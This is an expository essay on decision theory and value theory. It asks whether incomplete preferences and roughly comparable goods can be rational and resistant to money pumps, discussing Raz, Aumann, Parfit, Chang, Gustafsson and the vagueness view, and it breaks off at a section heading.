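# Incomplete Preferences and Roughly Comparable Goods: Can a Partial Ordering Be Rational and Safe from Exploitation?

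## Preference, indifference and the completeness axiom

Decision theory is the study of how people, firms and other agents should choose, given what they want and believe. The standard version starts from an agent's ranking of options and assumes that it covers every pair. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes the orthodox assumption that, given any two outcomes or lotteries over outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Economists call this assumption completeness. Many philosophers and economists doubt it, because some pairs of options seem hard to rank even though they aren't tied. The dispute is partly about whether a rational agent may leave such pairs unranked, and partly about whether doing so exposes the agent to a sure loss.

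In a much-used example from 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. Neither career seems better than the other, yet they do not seem equally good either. Raz was writing about the value of the careers, whereas decision theory deals with the chooser's attitudes to them. Those attitudes may not match the careers' value, but the example illustrates both.

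Weak preference is enough to define all the other preference relations. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, when the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. For the two careers, we can ask whether the agent regards the first as at least as good as the second, and whether the agent regards the second as at least as good as the first. Each answer is yes or no, so there are four possible states of mind.

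| Law ≿ music? | Music ≿ law? | The chooser's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | strict preference for law (law ≻ music) |
| no | yes | strict preference for music (music ≻ law) |
| yes | yes | indifference (law ∼ music) |
| no | no | preferential gap (law ∥ music) |

Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out the case in the bottom row of the table.

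Outside decision theory the vocabulary is less settled. Some writers use "incommensurable" for things that nobody can compare on a numerical scale, others for things that nobody can rank at all, and only some treat "incomparable" as a synonym. Whether two options are easy to rank also depends on the respect in which they are compared. The two careers may be easy to rank for financial security but hard to rank for sense of purpose. The hard case is comparing them on everything the chooser cares about.

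### The sweetening test

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because both relations are symmetric and in both the chooser strictly prefers neither option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, observes that if we took an agent who satisfies the standard theory and relabelled every indifference as a gap, the agent would behave as before and be no easier to exploit. The distinction therefore has no practical content unless some further feature separates gaps from indifference.

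The usual test for indifference is how the chooser responds to a small improvement. A sweetening of an option is a version that is slightly better in one respect the chooser cares about and otherwise the same; a souring is slightly worse in the same way. Let L be the legal career, M the musical career, and L+ the legal career with one extra dollar of lifetime pay. The chooser strictly prefers L+ to L. Suppose that the chooser is indifferent between L and M, and that weak preference is transitive, so that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z together imply X ≿ Z. Then L+ ≿ M, because L+ ≿ L and L ≿ M. If M ≿ L+ were also true, then L ≿ M and M ≿ L+ would give L ≿ L+, which contradicts the strict preference for L+ over L. So if the chooser is indifferent between the two careers, one extra dollar must make them strictly prefer the legal career.

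For most people it would not. A chooser who is torn between L and M will be just as torn between L+ and M, and by the argument above that chooser was never indifferent. On the working definition, any sweetening breaks indifference, whereas a gap survives at least some sweetenings, though not necessarily all. An extra $300,000 a year might make the agent prefer law, and Lederman notes that defenders of incomplete preferences generally accept that a large enough improvement to one option will produce a strict preference. In the odd case where the agent weakly prefers neither option but any souring would create a preference, Gustafsson counts the agent as indifferent. This shows that a gap's insensitivity to small changes is stipulated rather than discovered.

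The test assumes transitivity, and one can challenge it on that point. Gustafsson considers a person who prefers a free trip to Boston over one that costs a dollar, but claims to be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and either Boston trip. If we take this person at their word, their preferences are intransitive. But one can also say that "indifferent" was the wrong word, and that the person has a gap between the two cities and transitive preferences. Most defenders of gaps would describe the careers in this second way too.

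A gap is also different from not having thought about the question. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to arrive at a certain ranking if one were to make the comparison, much as a pocket calculator has a procedure for sums rather than a stored list of answers. On this account, the chooser has a gap only if, after comparing law and music, they would rank neither at least as high as the other. Eventually taking one of the jobs is weak evidence of a ranking, because someone can sign the law firm's contract without having ranked law against music.

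### Orderings, scales and permissible choices

A transitive ranking that satisfies completeness is a total ordering, which puts all options in a single line, with ties allowed. A partial ordering is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Adding M+, the musical career with an extra dollar, to the three options above gives four options and six pairs. The chooser prefers L+ to L and M+ to M, but may have no ranking between either legal career and either musical one. Four of the six pairs are then unranked, but the preferences are still consistent because no chain of preferences leads from one profession to the other.

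Textbooks often recommend choosing an option that is at least as good as every other available option. When only L and M are available, the chooser cannot follow this rule, because the chooser regards neither as at least as good as the other. The weaker rule of maximality permits any option as long as the agent does not strictly prefer another available option to it, so both L and M are permissible. If L+ is added, L is no longer permissible, because the chooser strictly prefers L+ to it, but L+ and M both are. When preferences are complete, the two rules always permit the same options, so elementary treatments rarely discuss the difference.

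An ordering of either kind ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. An ordinal scale gives higher numbers to preferred options, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. This matters when the chooser faces risk. Suppose the chooser ranks the legal career above a job as a court clerk, and the clerk's job above unemployment. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 4 and 0. A coin toss between the legal career and unemployment has an average value of 5 on both scales. The clerk's job is worth more than the coin toss on the first scale but less on the second, so the ordinal ranking doesn't determine which the chooser should take.

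*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that economists who wanted to give up utility as a numerical quantity posed a serious threat to the idea of maximising its average. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a solution in 1926. He showed that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal enough to recover a cardinal scale, not just the order of the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

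### The four axioms and the expected utility theorem

The modern form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach applies four axioms to preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness and transitivity are two of the axioms, now extended from careers to gambles over careers.

The third axiom, independence, says that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, they also strictly prefer a lottery with probability p of X, and otherwise Z, to a lottery with the same probability p of Y, and otherwise the same Z. The idea is that Z is common to both lotteries, so it should not affect the comparison. Many people violate this axiom. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first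 pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option.

The continuity axiom excludes infinitely large differences in preference. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then the agent must prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and must prefer Y to some other gamble between X and Z. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar, violates continuity.

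The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes. (The version here is for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.) In words, the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. The function is cardinal: one may choose its zero point and its unit freely, as with a temperature scale, and everything else is then fixed. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a proof that a computer has checked.

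We can set a utility scale by giving the legal career utility 1 and unemployment utility 0. We then offer the chooser either the clerk's job or a lottery that gives the legal career with probability p and unemployment otherwise, and vary p until the chooser is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the clerk's job has utility 0.7. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such break-even point. Suppose we replace the clerk's job with the musical career, and the ordinary legal career with a seat on the country's highest court. A chooser with gaps in their preferences may take the lottery when p is 0.95, refuse it when p is 0.5, and have no ranking for any p in a broad range between. In that case, no single number represents the utility of the musical career.

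The theorem therefore has to assume completeness. Any two real numbers stand in some order, so an agent whose preferences match a ranking by average utility automatically has complete preferences. If the career chooser's preferences have a gap, it follows only that no such function represents them. Neither the axioms nor the conclusion refers to trades, losses or exploitation. *From Axioms to Algorithms* does explain transitivity's appeal by noting that cyclic preferences would expose a person to exploitation, but that is a reason for accepting an axiom, and the proof doesn't use it. A separate argument is needed to show that departures from expected utility make an agent worse off.

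### Dominated plans and money pumps

The separate argument is usually a story about trading. A plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another available plan. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the classic case in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a modest loss of salary, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. The candidate starts with A. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate now has A again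 but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

As it stands the story proves little, because the candidate does not foresee the later offers. Suppose the candidate knows there will be exactly three offers and reasons backwards from the last. Holding B, the candidate would pay to return to A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and less money. The candidate would rather stop at C, and therefore takes the first trade, refuses the second, and avoids paying for A, which was free.

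Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards again, the candidate would accept C at the last stage, because C beats A. At the second stage the choice is therefore between B and C, and the candidate would take B. At the first stage it is between A minus $20 and B, so the candidate pays as long as the preference for A over B is worth more than $20. But refusing all three offers would have left the candidate with A at no cost, so paying is a dominated plan. This pump is forcing, in the sense that the candidate's preferences require each step. The rarity of such offers doesn't affect the argument, because Gustafsson's premise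 is that rationality should not depend on the luck of whom one meets.

The career chooser prefers L+ to L and does not rank M against either, so there is no cycle of this kind for a dean to exploit. The money-pump argument for completeness depends on whether some cleverer series of offers can exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps.

### Early doubts and the positions that followed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were unsure of completeness, and conceded in 1944 that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two alternatives is preferable nor that they are equally desirable. The game theorist Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought that other axioms were also inaccurate as descriptions of behaviour, but that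 completeness, unlike them, was hard to accept even as a standard for rational people to live up to. Later summaries sometimes leave out this second objection. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), for instance, reports only that Aumann found the axiom too strong to describe economic behaviour.

Aumann offered several reasons. Some comparisons involve far-fetched situations that the person will never face, and others are too complicated for anyone's intuition. These two reasons are weaker because they may show only that people have not worked out their preferences, and an account like Gustafsson's, on which a preference is a disposition, can accommodate much of this. The remaining reason is harder to explain away. A person might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the chances are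 swapped, and decline to name an exact break-even point. This person has thought about the choice and has rough preferences, like the career chooser, who reaches no verdict within a band of probabilities. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases, and then developed a utility theory without the axiom. Lederman counts the economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among later defenders of the same judgement.

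Those who follow Raz and Aumann hold that preferential gaps are real and that a rational person may have them. Derek Parfit's view that some goods are only roughly comparable is closely related. Others deny that hard choices reveal gaps. They think the legal career is better than the musical one, worse, or exactly as good, and that either the chooser doesn't know which, or "at least as good as" is a vague expression, like "bald", and the two careers are a borderline case. Gustafsson grants that people can have preferential gaps but argues that rationality forbids them. This is compatible with Raz's claim about the careers themselves, since one could agree that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, and still think that a rational chooser has to form a complete preference between them.

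## Parfit's case that some goods are only roughly comparable

Raz claims only that neither of the two careers is better and that they are not equally good. Derek Parfit (1984) thought that we can often say more. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines three candidates for a literary prize, a Novelist and two Poets. We might judge that neither the Novelist nor the First Poet is worse than the other. Parfit held that this judgment still compares them. Many poets would be worse candidates than this Novelist, and many novelists would be worse candidates than the First Poet, so we say something about the merits of these two when we place them "in the same league." He called this relation rough comparability.

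Suppose next that the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Two poets are easier to compare than a poet and a novelist, so we can make finer judgements about them. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equally good, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist. Parfit thinks we can instead judge that the Second Poet is better than the First, but that neither poet is better or worse than the Novelist. The Second Poet plays the same role here as the legal career with an extra dollar, although Parfit, like Raz, is discussing how good things are, not what anyone prefers.

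Parfit accepts that some comparisons are rough only because we know too little, but he believes that others are intrinsically rough. He denies that either Proust or Keats must have been the greater writer, or else that they were exactly as great as each other, because there could not be such precision even in principle. He adds that differences between poets and novelists can still be large or small, since Shakespeare is a much greater writer than P. G. Wodehouse, while Swinburne is at best not much greater than Wodehouse. In 1984 Parfit gave little argument for the claim about Proust and Keats, and relied on his readers finding an exact tie absurd.

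### From roughness to imprecision

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, renamed the idea imprecision and tried to explain where it comes from. One painful ordeal can be exactly twice as bad as another if the pain is equally intense and lasts twice as long. But if two ordeals differ greatly in both intensity and length, there is no scale for weighing intensity against length, so there is no precise truth about whether, and by how much, one is worse. Parfit insisted that someone who knew all the facts would know that the comparison is imprecise, and that the imprecision is not due to ignorance or vague concepts.

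Parfit attributed the assumption that all goods are precisely comparable to what he called the Linear Model, which treats value as a position on a line. Suppose one thing starts out better than another, deteriorates smoothly, and ends up worse. On the Linear Model, the two must be exactly equal in value at some moment. Parfit thought it obvious that things of very different kinds are never exactly equal, and concluded that their value is not a position on a line. The same argument rules out representing their value with real numbers. An opponent can instead keep the Linear Model and accept that there is a moment of exact equality which nobody could identify.

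Parfit defines two things as imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but a third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Imagine someone who could become a doctor, a fairly successful writer, or a slightly more successful writer. Life as the fairly successful writer might be no worse than life as the doctor, which might be no worse than life as the more successful writer. But the fairly successful writer's life is worse than the more successful writer's, so "not worse than" is not transitive.

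Replying to the philosopher Simon Kirchin in *Responses* (2017), Parfit contrasted "not worse than" with "at least as good as", which is transitive. If completeness holds, the two relations coincide, because anything that is not worse must be at least as good. Without completeness, "not worse than" also covers unranked pairs, so it need not be transitive. Parfit also argued that, contrary to a common assumption, X can be better than Y in one way and no worse in any other without being better overall, if "no worse" only means imprecisely equal. For example, a legal career might pay slightly more than a musical one and be no worse for friendship, interest or sense of purpose, and still not be the better career.

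### Why he wanted the notion

Parfit needed rough comparability for a problem in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off they should be. He gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even if its members' lives were barely worth living. He found this very hard to accept, but there are strong arguments for it.

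In one of them, A is a population with a very high quality of life. A+ adds a second group of the same size, whose lives are worth living but less good, and who affect nobody else. B has as many people as A+, all with the same quality of life, which is lower than in A. The worse-off group gains more in the move from A+ to B than the better-off group loses. A+ seems not to be worse than A, and B seems better than A+. If "not worse than" meant "at least as good as", B would have to be better than A, and repeating the steps would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the populations can be only roughly comparable, it follows only that B is not worse than A. If B were worse than A, then A+, which is worse than B, would also be worse than A. By the same reasoning, a still larger population C is not worse than B, but C can be worse than A.

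In 2016 Parfit compared a world of N people at level 100 with a larger world of N people at level 101 and a million times as many at level 95. He agreed that the larger world is better. If everyone in the larger world were instead at level 99, then, taking the numbers at face value, N people would lose two levels each and a million times as many would gain four. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit had to say that this change is not an improvement and that the two large worlds are only imprecisely equally good. He conceded that this is not plausible in itself, but defended it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. The literary prize example is better evidence for rough comparability, because the judgement there is not motivated by the need to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

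Parfit's proposal has had a mixed reception. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that it still has objectionable implications. John Broome says the step-by-step argument Parfit was trying to answer is an instance of a "continuum fallacy". If Broome is right, the argument can be blocked without imprecision. But one can believe that Proust and Keats are only roughly comparable without taking a position on population size.

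### The small-improvement argument

The reasoning about the two Poets is an instance of what the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, called the small-improvement argument. This argument applies the sweetening test to value instead of preference. With L, M and L+ as before, it runs as follows.

1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
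4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.
5. So L and M are not equally good. (If they were, L+ would be better than M by 2 and 4, contrary to 3.)
6. So L is not better than M, not worse than M, and not equally good.

Chang lists only the first three premises in her statement of the argument. Premise 4, transitivity across equality, lets us draw a conclusion about L and M from the judgements about L+. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, regards this premise as a conceptual truth about "better" and "equally good".

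Rabinowicz finds essentially the same argument in Ronald de Sousa (1974), Broome (1978) and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), as well as in Parfit and Raz. According to Chang, de Sousa applied it to attitudes of preference and indifference, while Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements. The version about preferences is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a hint of it to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, and a full statement to Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited Howard Raiffa. Broome has since become a leading defender of the view that such examples show only vagueness.

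Raz called the possibility of improving one option without making it better than the other "the mark of incommensurability", but he did not think the mark is always present. Rabinowicz points out that Raz allowed that two options might not be equally good, with neither better than the other, even though anything better than one is better than the other. The argument would miss these cases, just as the sweetening test misses the corresponding cases for preferences.

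Premises 1 and 3 are open to doubt because the options in these examples are very different from each other, which is where our judgement is least reliable. Chang answers with a case in which the judge has special authority. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. A sceptic would have to say that one of the original drinks tastes better to you or that they taste equally good, but that you cannot find out which is true. That is hard to believe about taste, but easier to believe about careers, where nobody has this kind of authority. For those cases Chang replies, less decisively, that people often come away from long and careful comparison with positive evidence that neither option is better, and that a sceptic needs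 to explain why they would all be mistaken.

She also has a version that does not depend on any particular verdict. Take two careers of very different kinds, and raise or lower the pay in one of them a dollar at a time. With enough extra pay it is better than the other career, and with enough taken away it is worse. Assume that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary the adjustable career is neither better nor worse than the other. The two cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the adjustable career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. The adjustable career is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. This version depends on the assumption about the dollar, which critics suspect seems true only because "better"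 is vague.

### How much transitivity the argument needs

Someone who accepts all the judgements about L, L+ and M can still reject premise 4. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) formally analyse the exact role of transitivity. They treat the small improvement as one of three possible small amendments, alongside a slight worsening and a variant that the chooser finds exactly as good. Their results apply to both value and preference. In terms of preference, the chooser in each case strictly prefers neither L nor M.

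| Change to L | What the chooser reports about M | Condition needed to infer a gap between L and M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sweetening (L+ ≻ L) | no strict preference for L+ over M | if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| souring (L ≻ L−) | no strict preference for M over L− | if X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| neutral variant (L* ∼ L) | a strict preference between L* and M | if X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ∼ Z |

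The neutral variant is the least familiar of these. Van Hees and colleagues illustrate it with a music lover who has no strict preference between a 1966 recording of a Wagner opera and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts. She enjoys the two concerts equally but prefers the second to the opera because of a song Dylan sang only that night. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the opera and the first concert, so she must have a gap between them.

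The main theorem is that the inference to a gap between L and M is valid if and only if the condition in the last column holds for the three options involved. Full transitivity is sufficient for every condition in that column. A weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, supports only the conclusion that there is a gap either between L and M or between L+ and M, though we may not know which. An agent is Suzumura-consistent if, whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. If such an agent is indifferent between L and M, it cannot weakly prefer M to L+, because the chain from L to M to L+ would conflict with its strict preference for L+ over L. It also does not strictly prefer L+ to M, so there is a gap between L+ and M. If the agent is not indifferent between L and M, the gap is between those two.

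Without any such condition, the judgements do not rule out completeness. Van Hees and colleagues show that they always fit a ranking that is complete and acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences returns to its starting point. For the careers, the chooser could strictly prefer L+ to L and be indifferent between M and each of them. Gustafsson's traveller, choosing between Boston and Austin, has the same pattern of preferences. Raleigh argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that one can instead begin with completeness, keep the judgements about small improvements, and conclude that transitivity fails. The small-improvement argument therefore supports gaps only for someone with an independent reason to trust transitivity more than completeness.

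If two careers are exactly equally good, it is hard to see how something could be better than one of them and not the other. Completeness has no similar support, since nothing in the meaning of "better" obviously requires that one of any two things be at least as good as the other, though some philosophers argue that the grammar of comparatives does require it. It is less clear whether preferences must meet these two conditions, because a person can simply have attitudes that violate either one.

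Van Hees and colleagues also deny that the argument threatens rational choice. If the ranking is complete and acyclic, some option is at least as good as every other, so the chooser can pick it. If the ranking is incomplete but Suzumura-consistent, no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. They take this to exclude money pumps, and conclude that small amendments may be a problem only for an agent whose ranking is complete. That agent strictly prefers L+ to L but regards M as exactly as good as either, and so could be led from L+ to M to L and then charged for returning to L+.

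This reassurance depends, as they say, on whether Suzumura consistency is enough for rational choice. Suzumura consistency excludes money pumps that depend on cycles of weak preference. But under the rule of maximality, an agent with gaps in its preferences may be free to make the same two swaps, since it strictly prefers neither L+ to M nor M to L. The theorems do not settle whether such an agent is safe from exploitation.

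### Incomparable, roughly equal or on a par

The conclusion of the small-improvement argument is only that certain relations do not hold between L and M. Raz inferred from it that the careers are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a separate reason he had for believing in incomparability. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example also concerns special relationships, and doesn't obviously extend to a choice between two careers.

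In 1986, James Griffin described such pairs as roughly equal. In this sense, A and B are roughly equal if neither is worse than the other and something can be better than B without being better than A. The difference between them need not be small, and the choice need not be unimportant. This is close to Parfit's view, but what Griffin meant is disputed. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, at first took his rough equality to be the same as her own notion, but later suspected that he meant a kind of indeterminacy.

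Chang proposes a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Many definitions rule this out, because they take "incomparable" to mean that none of the usual three relations holds. She replies with a story about a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". When a member catches a fish exactly as good as a neighbour's, he declares the two fish incomparable. We would think that he had overlooked a relation, not that he was using a different definition. If so, our notion of comparability doesn't come with a fixed list of relations, and it is an open question whether our list of three is complete.

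Chang describes the four relations by the difference in value between two things. If one is better, the difference has a size and favours that thing. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither, and if they are incomparable, there is no difference, not even a zero one. Parity is symmetric but not transitive, and nothing is on a par with itself. A difference with a size but no direction is an odd idea, and Chang admits that lengths and weights never differ in this way, but she thinks we should not expect creativity or justice to behave like length.

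Chang then asks whether Parfit had the same thing in mind, and distinguishes two readings of his work. On the neutral reading, two things are imprecisely comparable if the difference between them has a magnitude that no unit can measure. For example, achieving a lifetime's ambition does far more for a life than eating a fine meal, but not 6.4 times more. This reading leaves open how many basic relations there are, and Chang accepts it. On the trichotomous reading, there are only three basic relations, each with a precise and an imprecise form. Parfit sometimes listed these six relations in conversation, but Chang calls her evidence that he held this view mostly circumstantial.

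Chang objects to the trichotomous reading because the three pairs are not alike. Something imprecisely better than another thing is better than it, but two things that are imprecisely equal are not equal, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality is not. Imprecise equality must therefore be a relation of its own, which Chang suggests we call parity. This seems logically right, and Parfit could hardly deny it given his own account of transitivity. It is less clear how much they still disagree about once he grants it. Both think that the relation is a way of being comparable, that it survives small improvements, and that it is not transitive. One remaining disagreement is whether things of very different kinds can ever be exactly equal. Parfit thought they could not, whereas Chang sees no reason why coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate could not be exactly as enjoyable.

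### The chaining argument

To show that L and M are on a par rather than incomparable, Chang needs a reason to think they are comparable. She gives one in *The Possibility of Parity*, using the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. If the small-improvement argument applies to them, neither is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a sculptor slightly less creative than Michelangelo in one respect and otherwise the same, then another slightly worse than that one, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.

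The next step is the principle that if two very different things are comparable, a slight change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and by applying the principle repeatedly we reach Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, but none of the three usual relations holds between them, so a fourth must. The argument assumes only that comparability survives each small change, not that it is transitive.

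Chang restricts the principle because it is false in some cases. Suppose that we can compare two states of society only by the Pareto rule, on which one state is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and of 9 and 10 in the other, so the states are incomparable. If the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. A small change in one respect has made the states comparable. Chang therefore applies the principle only where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other, as we balance salary against working conditions.

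Enough small changes in one respect can introduce a new consideration. If a lawyer's pay rises in steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the job also makes the lawyer part of a social elite, and the steps are no longer changes in a single respect. Chang answers that this doesn't happen in every case. She needs only one case in which it doesn't, and the sculptors seem to be one.

The restriction to considerations that we can balance is more damaging to Chang's argument. Raz could say that hard cases are hard because we cannot balance the considerations in them, and that clear verdicts such as Mozart's superiority to Talentlessi need no balancing. Chang replies that no general rule like Pareto's seems to generate these verdicts. But her principle is also oddly asymmetric. Somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, a small improvement must take us from a sculptor who is less creative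 than Mozart to one who is not. Chang accepts that a small change can do this, but not that it can end comparability, because she takes incomparability to be the absence of any difference in value, which seems too large an effect for so small a cause. Someone who takes incomparability to be simply the failure of the usual three relations has no reason to agree. The argument also has the form of the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap, so "comparable" might itself be vague. The argument makes parity a serious possibility but does not refute Raz.

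### What the readings mean for someone who must choose

Suppose the law firm and the orchestra both want an answer by Friday. Whether the careers are incomparable, roughly equal or on a par makes no difference to the textbook rule or to maximality. In each case, neither career is at least as good as the other, and maximality permits both.

The readings have different implications on Chang's own view of justification. She holds that a choice is justified by some positive relation between the options. If the careers are incomparable, there is no such relation, and so no rational basis for choosing between them. If they are on a par, the chooser has sufficient reason for either, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chang adds that a chooser can then create a further reason by committing to one of them. Raz replies that incomparable options can each be supported by good reasons, and that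 these are enough to justify taking either. That seems adequate for the careers. A legal career is interesting and well paid whether or not anyone can compare it with a musical one, so the need to justify a choice is not in itself a strong argument for parity.

None of this shows that the chooser's preferences must have a gap. On an analysis by Rabinowicz, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, X is better than Y if we are rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if we may rationally prefer either one to the other. Two people with complete preferences could then rank law and music in opposite ways without either being mistaken about the value of the careers. So Gustafsson's ban on gaps is compatible with everything Parfit said about the Novelist and the Poets.

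Maximality permits a chooser with incomplete preferences to swap the better-paid legal job for the musical career, and later to swap the musical career for the legal job at its original, lower salary. Each swap is permissible on its own, but the chooser strictly prefers the job they started with to the one they end up with.

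## The rival view that hard comparisons are vague or unknown

The swaps from the better-paid legal job to music and from music to the worse-paid legal job are both permissible only if the chooser really has no ranking between law and music. Many philosophers think there is always a ranking, so that of any two careers, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. They think a choice is hard when it is indeterminate or unknown which of these holds. One can likewise say that the chooser prefers law, prefers music or is indifferent, but that it is indeterminate or unknown which.

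Indeterminacy here is the kind found in vague words. A man with a little hair may be a borderline case of "bald", and counting his hairs won't settle the matter. On a common account, due to the philosopher Kit Fine, a vague word has many sharpenings, or acceptable ways of making it exact. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. So "He is bald or he is not bald" is definitely true of the borderline man, although neither half is definitely true.

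### The small improvement on this reading

Suppose that how good a career is depends only on pay and sense of purpose, whose weights add up to 1. Suppose also that the meaning of "better career" limits the weight of pay to between 0.4 and 0.6 but doesn't settle it any further. The legal career L scores 9 for pay and 5 for purpose, and the musical career M scores 5 for pay and 9 for purpose. If pay has a weight of 0.6, L is better, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has a weight of 0.4, M is better by the same margin, and at 0.5 they tie. So none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" is definitely true of L and M, but it is definitely true that one of them applies.

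Now let L+ score 9.01 for pay. L+ is better than L on every sharpening, but whether it is better than M still depends on the weight, and the break-even weight has only moved from 0.5 to about 0.4994. A pay score above 11 would make law definitely better. There is therefore no answer about L and M, no answer about L+ and M, and a clear answer once the improvement is large enough. The same verdicts led Raz and Parfit to deny that such options are better, worse or equally good.

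The small-improvement argument fails on this reading because its premises are never true together. "L is neither better nor worse than M" is true only at a weight of exactly 0.5, and "L+ is not better than M" only at weights of about 0.4994 or less. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, suggest that people accept both premises because they use "not" to mean "not definitely", as when we say that someone is not bald, but not *not* bald either.

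Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument does not establish strict incomparability, because it fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives. This seems correct, but it doesn't support vagueness over a gap, since the same verdicts fit both. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, tries to shift the burden of proof by arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons. Everyone already accepts that "better" is vague, so anyone who posits a gap or a fourth value relation has to show that it explains something vagueness cannot.

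Chang thinks hard comparisons differ from borderline cases of vague terms. We may settle a borderline case of baldness either way, and two people who settle it differently do not really disagree. With two careers, she says, there is a further question about how to settle the matter, and people who answer it differently have a substantive disagreement. Dorr and colleagues reply with two series of careers, one in law and one in music, each improving in small steps. They interleave the series so that someone who thinks some careers cannot be ranked would refuse to rank any career against its neighbours in the other series. That person would also deny that, of two neighbours, one is a good career and the other is not. Yet if no two neighbours differ in this way, the best career in the series can be good only if the worst one is too, which is absurd. The difficulty with "good career" is plainly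 vagueness, and the difficulty with "better" doesn't feel any different. Disagreements about which careers are good are also just as substantive. This weakens Chang's test considerably, though it doesn't show that every hard comparison is vague.

### Broome's collapsing principle

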